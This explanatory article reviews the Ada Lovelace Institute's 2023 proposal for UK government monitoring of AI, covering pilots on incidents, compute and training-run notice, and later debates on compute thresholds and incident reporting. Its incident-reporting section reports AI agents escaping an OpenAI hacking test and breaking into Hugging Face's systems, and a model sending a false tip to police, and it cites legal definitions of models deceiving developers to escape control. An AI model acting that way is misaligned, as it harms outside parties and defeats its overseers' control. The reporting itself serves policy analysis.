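# "Keeping an eye on AI": the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 proposal for UK government monitoring of AI

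## What was the report, and why did it say government needed its own monitoring?

*Keeping an eye on AI* is a report of about forty pages that the Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada) published in July 2023. It discusses how the UK government could track who builds artificial intelligence (AI), where organisations use it, and what harm and benefit come of it. Ada concluded that the government lacked the means to do this and should start building them at once, beginning with three small pilot projects on AI incidents, computing power and the training of new models.

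Ada is an independent research institute. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on social policy, set it up in early 2018 with the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society and several other bodies. Elliot Jones wrote the report, with substantive contributions from Jenny Brennan, Connor Dunlop and Andrew Strait. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport (DCMS) supported the work through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, which supplied the initial hypotheses and asked for particular outputs. Ada added a disclaimer that the findings do not represent DCMS views or policy, but the funding suggests that somebody in government wanted the question answered.

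The report is based on a literature review. The researchers ran keyword searches on Google Scholar and on Elicit, a research assistance tool, and then followed the references in what they found. They did not run any surveys or experiments of their own, and some of their claims rest on a single earlier paper or blog post.

### The white paper

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published four months earlier on 29 March 2023, proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: AI systems should be safe and secure, organisations should be suitably open about them and able to explain what they do, the systems should treat people fairly, somebody should be accountable for them, and people affected should be able to challenge the outcome and get harm put right. Central functions within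 government would support the regulators, including a register of AI risks across the economy, horizon scanning (watching for new developments and the problems they may bring), help for companies with testing new products, and checks on whether the framework worked. The government planned to publish a roadmap within six months and to agree within a year which partner organisations would deliver the first functions. A first version of all the functions would follow "12 months or more after publication".

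On that schedule, the full set could not exist before the end of March 2024, which Ada thought too slow for such a fast-moving technology. Ada also wanted the government to monitor AI itself, whereas the function with "monitoring" in its title was mainly meant to measure the regulatory framework, for instance whether it was proportionate and helped innovation. Ada saw horizon scanning and risk assessment as natural places to monitor AI. It published its wider response to the white paper in a separate briefing the same month, *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), with 18 recommendations.

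### Measurement, monitoring and an earlier proposal

The report takes its vocabulary and much of its argument from Whittlestone and Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). Jess Whittlestone then worked at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They used "measurement" to mean collecting information that reduces uncertainty about a question, and "monitoring" to mean repeating measurements over time in a common format, so that officials can see changes and use them in policy.

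Their example of facial recognition shows the difference between one-off studies and monitoring. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial computer vision systems worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. The following year the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant gaps between demographic groups. Each study tested systems at one point in time, whereas a government that kept running such tests on the products for sale would be monitoring them. Ada was still making this distinction three years after its report. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026), a trade-press article, lists ongoing monitoring in place of one-off compliance exercises among the institute's recommendations.

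Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test deployed systems for harm, track research through publication counts and benchmarks, and judge how mature AI had become in fields that matter to policy. Government would set the aims and own the core infrastructure, but could contract out some of the work. They suggested eight pilot projects, including keeping a national record of harms and tracking who controls key inputs such as computing power. Ada's own list of pilots includes both ideas.

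The two proposals differ on access to company information. Whittlestone and Clark proposed that the government examine AI products much as an ordinary customer could. They said explicitly that they did not want privileged access to companies' intellectual property, though they allowed for some confidential sharing about security threats. Ada wanted the government to use powers that no customer has, and to obtain commercially sensitive information by agreement or, where necessary, by law. It also adapted the idea to British institutions, giving roles to sector regulators and to a central body that would deal directly with the developers of foundation models. These are AI models trained for many uses, on which other companies build their own products.

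### The case for monitoring

Ada began by arguing that government should monitor AI as it already monitors the economy and public health. Statisticians turn thousands of prices into one inflation figure, which guides economic policy and lets the public judge it. COVID-19 dashboards served a similar purpose for public health during the pandemic. Such figures are expensive to produce, but governments pay for them because, as Alexandre Lamfalussy of the European Monetary Institute put it in 1996, a policy that nobody can justify and explain will lack credibility.

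The analogy with inflation is a better argument that monitoring AI would be valuable than that it is feasible. Inflation has an agreed definition and a unit, while AI has neither. Data are also still missing for some of the qualities that Ada cared about. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found no standardised data for tracking fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

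Companies know far more about their AI systems than governments do. Ada argued that if this gap persists, accidents and misuse will become more frequent, and legislators will respond with hasty, ill-informed laws. Whittlestone and Clark predicted much the same in 2021, when they could still point out that the AI sector routinely published useful data. Ada's main example of how this had changed was GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship language model, released in March 2023. The accompanying technical report left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, how the company had assembled the training data, and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Ada accepted that a company may have good reasons to withhold such details, for instance to keep others from copying a dangerous capability, but objected that this left the company to decide what the government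 could know.

Later scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, support this. According to Stanford HAI, the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, with large gaps in disclosure about training data, computing power and effects after release.

Ada thought monitoring by outside researchers was worth supporting for experiments and niche subjects, but warned that relying on it would leave policy dependent on what developers chose to publish. Whittlestone and Clark had also argued that doing the core work in-house would teach government staff to analyse the technology and make the results more likely to reach policymakers. They recognised that a government could set up a measurement body that never connects with the people who make decisions. Partly for that reason, they recommended starting with small pilots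 that had a named policy customer, and Ada adopted this advice.

### Does knowing about rivals slow a race?

Ada's last argument was about races between countries, in which each neglects safety in order to be first. Ada argued that a government that knows how far others have got can avoid competing unnecessarily. The source is a blog post, Holden Karnofsky's *How major governments can help with the most important century* (2023), which makes a narrower claim. Karnofsky wrote that intelligence on other countries' AI would be essential if they were close to deploying dangerous systems, and that if they were not, it could prevent "premature and paranoid racing". He did not claim that it would calm anyone if a rival really were close. He also feared that governments were already far too inclined to see AI as a competition.

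Ada did not discuss published theory that weighed against its argument. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each able to move faster by skimping on precautions. More teams and more enmity between them could raise the danger. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk of disaster also rose as the teams knew more about one another's capabilities and about their own.

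A few months after Ada's report, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) showed that this result depends on the kind of race. The paper compared unknown, private and public information about capabilities. When capabilities are public, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, but rivals who discover that they are nearly level cut safety drastically to win. Which effect prevails depends on decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Public knowledge lowers the risk compared with private knowledge except where decisiveness is high. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that the 2013 finding holds only in highly decisive races.

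There is only limited evidence on how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired off participants who chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. The unsafe move brought a larger reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. In the comparisons planned in advance, neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent nor a player's general attitude to risk made a significant difference. Exploratory analysis found that players chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so, and that those who were behind took more risks than those ahead. The first effect is fairly robust, but the second reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment did not compare informed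 players with uninformed ones, so it cannot show whether hiding the score would have helped, but it does show how learning of a rival's recklessness might make others reckless too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the worry to governments, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind.

Ada's claim therefore holds for some races but fails for close ones in which a small lead decides everything, and those are the races people fear most. This claim is the weakest part of the case, but the rest does not depend on it, because a government can want to know about harm in British hospitals without having any view on foreign laboratories.

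### What to measure

Ada sorted the things that a government might track into five groups:

- **Inputs**, such as compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run a model.
- **Facts about the data and the model**, such as the number of parameters, the internal values that a model adjusts during training.
- **Development and deployment processes**, such as the tests that a developer ran and the scores the system got.
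- **Outputs and outcomes**, such as the number of documented accidents.
- **Externalities**, side effects that the price of a product leaves out, such as its environmental footprint.

The groups serve different purposes. Records of testing help a regulator work out whether carelessness caused a fault, and measuring carbon emissions is the first step towards making companies pay for them. Compute interested Ada most, because heavy use of it can reveal who is about to have a highly capable system. Ada, like Whittlestone and Clark, relied on a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which showed that language models get better at predicting text, in a regular way, as compute grows. It is reasonable to infer that better prediction leads to larger effects on society, but the paper did not show this.

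Ada also hoped that governments would publish some results as rankings, for example of the fairest systems, so that companies would compete to do well. One encouraging precedent is that IBM updated its system in response to Gender Shades.

### Why benchmarks and existing trackers fell short

In 2023, companies already scored their AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and competed for the highest scores. Ada objected partly because companies published these scores inconsistently and partly because the scores measured the wrong things. Most benchmarks covered accuracy and similar qualities, and there were no consistent tests for bias or wider social effects. A system could also score well because its developers had, by accident or on purpose, included the test questions in its training data, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the result from the score alone.

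The 2026 AI Index still showed this imbalance. Almost all leading developers reported results on general capability benchmarks, but most entries in Stanford HAI's table of safety and responsibility benchmarks were empty. Only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the benchmarks in that table. Developers do run such tests internally, but they rarely publish the results in a form that anyone can compare. A fairness test that suits a hiring tool may also be useless for a diagnostic tool.

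Ada then looked at seven projects with a broader view than benchmarks. The table gives their state in 2023.

| Tracker | Who ran it, and how often it appeared | What it collected | Main weakness, according to Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | Investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth; yearly | Their selection of the year's developments in research, industry, safety and politics | Dates quickly; may reflect investors' concerns |
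| State of AI Report Compute Index | Benaich and Hogarth; roughly monthly, with lapses | Size of computing clusters; which chips AI papers cite | Narrow; relies on what owners declare |
| AI Index | Stanford University; yearly | Research, benchmarks, investment, jobs, legislation | Dates quickly |
| Parameter, Compute and Data Trends | Epoch, a non-profit; continuous | Compute, cost and size of over 500 models since 1950, with estimates where developers published nothing | Misses unreleased and undocumented models |
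| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit; as reports arrive | Reports of harm and failure that editors have checked | Skewed towards prominent cases |
| Metaculus | A public benefit corporation; continuous | Combined forecasts from many volunteers | Few forecasts on some questions; unclear expertise |
| AI Watch | The European Commission's Joint Research Centre; yearly index, other reports irregularly | AI strategies, investment and uptake in Europe | Little beyond Europe; dashboards not live |

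Some of these efforts depended on unpaid volunteers or on small organisations that might stop at any time. The more serious problem was that they relied largely on information that was already public or that people chose to submit. Epoch could estimate the compute used for a model when its developer had not disclosed the figure, but it had no basis for an estimate if the company kept the model itself secret. AI Watch complicates Ada's argument because it shows that government ownership does not make data timely. A public body ran it for policymakers, and its dashboards still lagged.

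The AI Index is still published once a year, and the 2026 edition has nine chapters, with science, medicine, education and public opinion now getting one each from Stanford HAI. For incidents it relies mainly on the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Until 2022 the yearly figure had stayed below 100. Human editors check each submission, so the records are good but slow to produce. The coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous failures, much as Ada had said. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a rival monitor that automatically collects news reports in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month.

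One tracker records about as many incidents in a month as the other does in a year. Both show a steep rise, but because both rely heavily on journalism, it is unclear how much of that rise reflects more harm rather than wider use of AI or more press coverage. Such counts omit incidents that regulators hear about but newspapers don't, which Ada wanted the government to add.

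## How would the information be collected?

Unlike the private trackers, a government can require every developer to report the same facts in the same format. Ada suggested that these facts include the compute used for each model and the size, type and origin of its training data. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could help enforce this by asking for the paperwork before letting a customer train a model. They would also report how much compute customers used.

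Some of this information should not be made public, such as datasets full of sensitive personal details or the inner workings of a model that could help criminals run personalised fraud. For this information, Ada preferred to begin with an exchange in which companies would warn the government what a new system could do and how they planned to release it, and would get regulatory advice in return. If companies did not cooperate, the government could impose a legal duty to disclose on systems above a risk threshold, defined by compute or by capabilities in high-risk fields. Ada did not specify which new statutory powers this would require. It also recognised that British powers often do not apply abroad, where many of the most capable systems are developed.

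In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had given it access voluntarily. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A government would also have to keep such evidence secret, but its officials could see it and act on it.

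### Before a system is released

Ada wanted regulators to collect some of the information, rather than leaving it all to central government. The regulators of medicines and of care providers, for example, already deal with the makers of diagnostic tools and can judge what a test result means in a hospital. Ada described eight mechanisms that regulators could use, three of which operate before a product reaches the public.

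Model cards and datasheets are standard documents in which a developer records what a model is for, what data went into it and where it is likely to fail. Google and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face already used model cards in 2023. If a regulator set out what these documents must contain in its sector, it could compare products. Enforcing the standard across a whole sector would be difficult, especially against companies that operate mainly in other countries.

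In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with a temporary exemption from the rules. The regulator sees the product early and can ask questions, but setting up a sandbox takes time and resources. Ada cited a 2019 report on financial technology which found that a sandbox typically took at least six months to develop even in rich countries, and 18 months in one developing economy. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for it had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. These figures come from finance and predate AI sandboxes, so they are only a rough guide. A sandbox also tests one product in controlled conditions, so the regulator learns little from it about the whole market.

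Multi-agency advice services answer companies' questions about several sets of rules at once, and the agencies learn from those questions what companies are building. Four British health bodies already ran one for AI in health and social care. Such a service takes a lot of staff time and works only if the agencies share what they hear. Like sandboxes, it mostly reaches companies that come forward, and is unlikely to reach those with something to hide.

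### After release

A regulator with legal powers can inspect and audit AI systems without relying on companies' goodwill. It can demand records of how a company built and tested a system, and check how the system treats different users. Ada drew on a 2022 survey by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, in which auditors almost unanimously named uncooperative companies and weak enforcement as their largest barriers. Non-disclosure agreements also often kept them from publishing results. Statutory powers could remove these obstacles, but no regulator could audit more than a fraction of the systems in use. Ada advised concentrating on systems that were high-risk, poorly understood or hard to examine in any other way.

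Whistleblowers can reveal problems that standard forms don't cover. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects British workers who report wrongdoing in the public interest, usually to a suitable outside body. But whistleblowing provides information only when someone decides to speak, and the legal protection doesn't always work.

Rewards, such as a share of any fine, are meant to persuade staff to report problems when concern alone would not. They may also tempt employees to keep quiet until the likely fine has grown, or to bypass the company's own reporting channels. Two British financial regulators told Parliament in 2014 that they had seen no empirical evidence that rewards brought in more or better disclosures. Ada cited this finding nine years later, and it leaves rewards with the least support of the eight mechanisms.

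Incident reporting requires organisations to tell a regulator when a specified event occurs. Data protection law, for instance, gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach. This mechanism comes closest to monitoring as Ada defined it, because reports keep arriving in a set format and officials can count them. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and her colleagues, 152 people who audited algorithms or did closely related work ranked systematic reporting of harm third among 13 priorities for regulators, which is unsurprising because they would use the data themselves. Companies may under-report for fear of penalties, and a change in the reporting standard can make earlier and later figures hard to compare. A partial remedy, which many countries use for workplace injuries, is to check employers' reports against surveys of households and employers.

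An ombudsman learns about harm by investigating complaints from the people who suffer it. In 2018 Sweden's equality ombudsman investigated how a state-owned bank's algorithm scored the credit risk of people over 60, and the bank changed its rules. Ada put the budgets of large British ombudsman schemes at between the low tens of millions of pounds and about £250 million, using plans and accounts from 2022 and 2023. The top figure is the Financial Ombudsman Service's budget, not a forecast for a new AI office. A more basic problem than cost is that people can complain only if they suspect that something went wrong, and existing ombudsmen have struggled to investigate automated decisions fully.

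### A central body for foundation models

Hundreds of products can share one foundation model. If each sector regulator questioned the model's developer separately, they would duplicate work and might make conflicting demands. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested a central body that would gather concerns from all the regulators, look for recurring faults, question the developer and share the answers with them.

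As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer updates its foundation model, and the new version starts filling gaps in records with plausible guesses. A diagnostic tool built on the model then fills in a normal result for a blood test that the patient never had. The medicines regulator hears about it and treats it as a fault in one medical device. A lending product built on the same model inserts a guess for an applicant's missing income, and the financial regulator receives what looks like a complaint about unfair lending. Neither regulator has reason to contact the other. The central body sees both reports, notices that the two products use the same version of the model, and asks the developer what changed. It can then warn the regulators of schools, courts and energy networks before they have cases of their own.

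The connection is visible only if each regulator records which model and version a product uses. The companies that sell the products would have to know and disclose this, so the central body would need accurate records from them as well as direct contact with the model's developer.

### The three pilots

The first pilot would be a national public repository of harms, failures and unintended consequences from AI systems in use, and of potential risks from systems still in development. It would combine the approach of the AI Incident Database with regulators' unpublished cases. In support, Ada cited a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues of 51 experts who worked at frontier AI labs, or on frontier AI governance in universities and civil society. Of these experts, 96 per cent agreed that frontier labs should report safety incidents and near misses to the state. This is decent evidence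 that people close to the labs accept reporting in principle, but the survey did not cover hospitals, banks or small software companies, which would have to supply many of the repository's cases.

For the compute pilot, officials would regularly collect data on how much compute organisations use, and expect to need, to train and run models. The data would come from financial reports, import duties, export controls and whatever companies volunteered in government forecasting exercises. Ada chose compute partly because it is much easier to monitor than data or talent. The results might later form the basis for compulsory reporting by large users and cloud providers.

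Ada's third request was that organisations tell the government when they plan a large training run. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had just promised the UK early or priority access to their models for safety research. Advance notice would warn officials before there was a model to examine. Ada did not say how large a run had to be, and it admitted that nobody knew how much time the government would need or what it could do with that time. A GovAI proposal from the previous month had outlined a voluntary version of this reporting.

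### Compute as a proxy for capability

Ada called compute a promising proxy "currently", but warned that more efficient training, specialised models or new architectures could weaken it. They have since done so, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with policy writers at Google DeepMind, explains. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the compute used to train a model. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. Developers have since found that further training in step-by-step reasoning brings much larger gains per unit of compute.

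Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on a set of difficult science questions and 50 per cent on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 per cent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for the original pretraining, although o1 also spent longer on each answer.

Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance using 3 per cent of its training compute. A rule that counts only the small model's own training would leave out the large model's training, which the small model's performance depends on. Tools such as web search add abilities after training.

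Google DeepMind has an interest in how governments set compute thresholds, but the article does not argue for abandoning them. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before it begins, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and the most capable models will probably still be among the most expensive. Epoch AI therefore sees compute as a way to pick out models for closer examination. That would suit Ada's request for notice of training runs quite well, but it gives less support to Ada's hope that compute data would reveal high-risk capabilities.

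Pretraining did not stall, although early in 2025 there was also reason to think it would. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) pointed to growing evidence that it might be "hitting a wall", which would have undermined laws built around model scale. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements for 13 models, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

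Compute data alone might not have revealed or explained such a change. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed most of the current acceleration to help from AI.

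Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −log *p* over a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better.

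Anthropic's reply came from Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 paper on scaling laws had supplied Ada's argument for monitoring compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected to relying on it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

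Average losses are also hard to compare between developers because they split text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's software splits words into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models each have a total loss of 20 on the same passage, but one developer splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 40, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.5. The second model looks much better even though both predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this if everyone used the same test text, but OpenAI took its text from its own codebase.

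Compute and loss both miss much of what happens after pretraining. But officials can learn something about compute from imports, company accounts and cloud providers, whereas they can learn a model's loss only from the developer or by testing the model themselves. This difference in access is a good reason to keep the compute pilot, alongside direct tests of what models can do. Developers may also volunteer some of the data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, includes figures on how the company divides its compute.

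### Incident reporting and the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One of the models behind the agents had not been released. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. The experts in the 2023 survey wanted labs to report this sort of event to government. California already had a reporting law, SB 53, but state officials said the incident did not meet its threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

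California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a reportable incident, which has four categories. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of them require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the event shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face breach might meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets them all. They also consider the law circular, since officials may need the details in a report to work out whether the company had to send one.

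GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, found gaps in Europe too. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require that lessons be routinely shared with other developers. The brief recommends that reporting duties cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigation of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and trials of "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage developers to report early and candidly.

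OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Meanwhile, the state used other powers. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and by November had sued the company over the breach, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can produce far more detail than a short incident form, but it is slow and gives a company good reason to be careful about what it volunteers.

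The case also exposes a gap in Ada's repository. Ada planned to add unpublished reports from existing regulators, but a sector regulator is unlikely to hear about a model that a company is still testing in-house. The repository was also meant to cover potential risks from systems in development, which helps only if someone is required to report them. Officials could have learned from notice of a training run that a new model was coming, but they would not have learned that it had escaped from a test.

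It is hard to decide what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses, but found no agreed definition as of July 2025. The US government has since drafted one in voluntary guidance from October 2026, which Hoefer describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). It covers significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance separately defines near misses as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The Hugging Face breach appears to fit the main definition, with no need to argue about whether it was catastrophic or involved deception.

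Even with a wider definition, companies would still be afraid to put incidents in writing, because, as Hoefer points out, a frank account of what failed and when engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. Safe harbours might ease that fear, but they cannot make a developer notice an incident sooner. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic detected it only in late September and told the police in early October, so even a duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have left the police uninformed for about two months.

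## Where did the proposal stand in the 2023 debate on UK AI regulation?

The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote its monitoring proposal to fit the white paper's plans, and matched the work to three of the central functions, namely horizon scanning, cross-sectoral risk assessment and support for innovators. The last is a less obvious place for monitoring, but officials who help companies test products also learn what those companies are about to sell. The institute objected mainly to the delay, and wanted small pilots to start producing evidence of actual harms and benefits while ministers were still designing the rules.

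### Coverage, capability and urgency

Ada's wider response, *Regulating AI in the UK*, drew on two expert roundtables, a public survey and a commissioned legal analysis. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not ask the government to drop its five principles or its reliance on existing regulators. It set three tests for whether they would work:

- **Coverage:** whether the principles would apply across the whole economy.
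- **Capability:** whether regulators and others had the powers and money to apply them.
- **Urgency:** whether they would take effect soon enough.

Ada pointed out that recruitment, benefits administration, retail and much of education and policing had no regulator with clear overall responsibility. It asked the law firm AWO to work through three hypothetical cases, assuming that the white paper's plans went ahead and that Parliament passed a pending bill to loosen data protection law. The cases were an employer using AI to manage shifts, a mortgage lender using it to analyse applicants' biometric data, and a government chatbot advising people claiming benefits.

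AWO thought a regulator had a moderate chance of preventing harm in the mortgage case, because the Financial Conduct Authority focuses on one sector and has strong powers. It thought prevention was unlikely in the workplace case and very unlikely in the chatbot case, because those depended on the data protection and equality regulators, which lacked powers, resources and sources of information. These are lawyers' judgements about invented cases, so they don't show how often such harm happens. But a repository of harms and the "AI ombudsman" that Ada wanted the government to pilot for people with nowhere else to complain would start to supply some of the missing information.

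The Institute for Government, a think tank, shared the concern about regulators' capability. Its explainer *Artificial intelligence* notes that the British approach relies on every regulator maintaining its own expertise and keeping up with the technology. Some regulators had warned the government that they might have no legal basis for considering the principles. Ada wanted a statutory duty to consider them, backed by progress reports to Parliament. It also wanted much more funding, and noted that regulating civil aviation or nuclear power costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more.

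*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic assessment, is more favourable to the sector-led approach. It argues that leaving AI to existing regulators had already produced several novel initiatives suited to their context, and might produce more. It criticises the central government's growing emphasis on promoting innovation by weakening checks. This is compatible with Ada's view, since good regulation in one area, such as medicines, does not help people harmed in another, such as job applicants unfairly rejected by a recruitment tool.

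Ada expected that by mid-2024 risky foundation models would already be part of everyday products and bad practices would be harder to correct. Two of its recommendations on urgency concern monitoring.

### Recommendations 15 and 16

Recommendation 15 was to invest in pilot projects that would improve the government's understanding of trends in AI research, development and use. Ada suggested that the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million, should run them. Officials then depended largely on industry for this knowledge, and Ada feared they would end up fitting regulation to the needs of the companies that already dominated the market. If the pilots succeeded, the central functions could take them over.

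Two of the suggested pilots, the repository of harms and the collection of compute data, also appear in *Keeping an eye on AI*. The third, which was new, would develop benchmarks and tests for the harm that foundation models might do. Some tests would examine the underlying model, for instance how often it produces abuse or falsehoods, how readily it explains how to make a bomb, and its environmental impact. Others would examine products adapted for a particular sector, such as a medical diagnostic tool.

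Recommendation 16 was to begin introducing compulsory reporting for developers of foundation models that operate in the UK or sell to British organisations. Ada proposed that the Taskforce work out the requirements with industry, starting with voluntary or contractual arrangements before legislation. Developers would tell the government when they began large training runs. They would also provide access to training data, results of their internal audits and information about supply chains.

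| Proposal | *Keeping an eye on AI* | *Regulating AI in the UK* |
|---|---|---|
| Public repository of harms | Pilot | Pilot |
| Regular data on compute | Pilot | Pilot |
| Tests of models for harm | No pilot, though government could help shape benchmarks | Pilot |
| Notice of large training runs | Pilot, at the government's request | Part of the reporting duty, possibly voluntary at first |
| Who would run the pilots | Government, with no body named | Probably the Foundation Model Taskforce |

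The second list is better because a test examines the model itself, whereas a repository records harm that has already happened and compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A legal duty also applies to companies that would refuse a request.

Ada proposed that the reporting duty cover all "powerful" foundation models available in the UK. It did not want to limit the duty to "frontier" models, the most capable ones at a given time, because that term is hard to define and its meaning would keep changing. But "powerful" is no easier to define. A working rule would need a threshold, and Ada did not suggest one.

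### Voluntary or compulsory reporting

The main alternative to a legal duty was a voluntary scheme that Ada cited in both publications. Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, published in June 2023, suggested that leading labs send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit. A lab would submit a first version before training a model and fuller ones during training and before and after release. The reports would cover the compute used, the type, number and location of the chips, and every test of the model's abilities and harmful tendencies. Ideally, labs would notify the government at least a month before training began and again a month before release.

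The scheme would need only a policy manager and two technical experts. They would turn the reports into advice for regulators, standards bodies and national security officials. Mulani and Whittlestone based the plan on interviews with policy researchers, civil servants and lab staff.

Three labs had just promised the government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone thought access alone was not enough. Labs could run some tests that the government could not, and some facts about a model are impossible to learn by using it. Labs could also report on a model before it was finished. The plan asked for much more information from inside the labs than Whittlestone's 2021 proposal with Jack Clark, partly because labs had since become more secretive.

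They had two reasons for keeping the scheme voluntary. Labs that feared how officials would use test results might avoid tests that could reveal risks, so the government might have to offer assurances, perhaps including some protection from liability. Compulsory or duplicate reporting might also reduce the amount and quality of the information labs shared. These are good reasons to start with a voluntary scheme, as Ada was also willing to do. But a voluntary scheme covers only the labs that join, and officials may most need information from a lab that refuses.

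The UK government wanted to wait before legislating, and set out its reasons most fully in its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation. It accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation, but argued that binding rules introduced too soon could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. It would legislate only if it doubted that all the relevant companies would follow voluntary measures, found that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and was confident that new rules would reduce those risks significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition.

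This is a reasonable case against detailed safety requirements when nobody knows which ones work. It is a much weaker case against a duty to report, because reports would give the government some of the understanding it was waiting for. The response also conceded that companies' commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage if more firms built highly capable systems.

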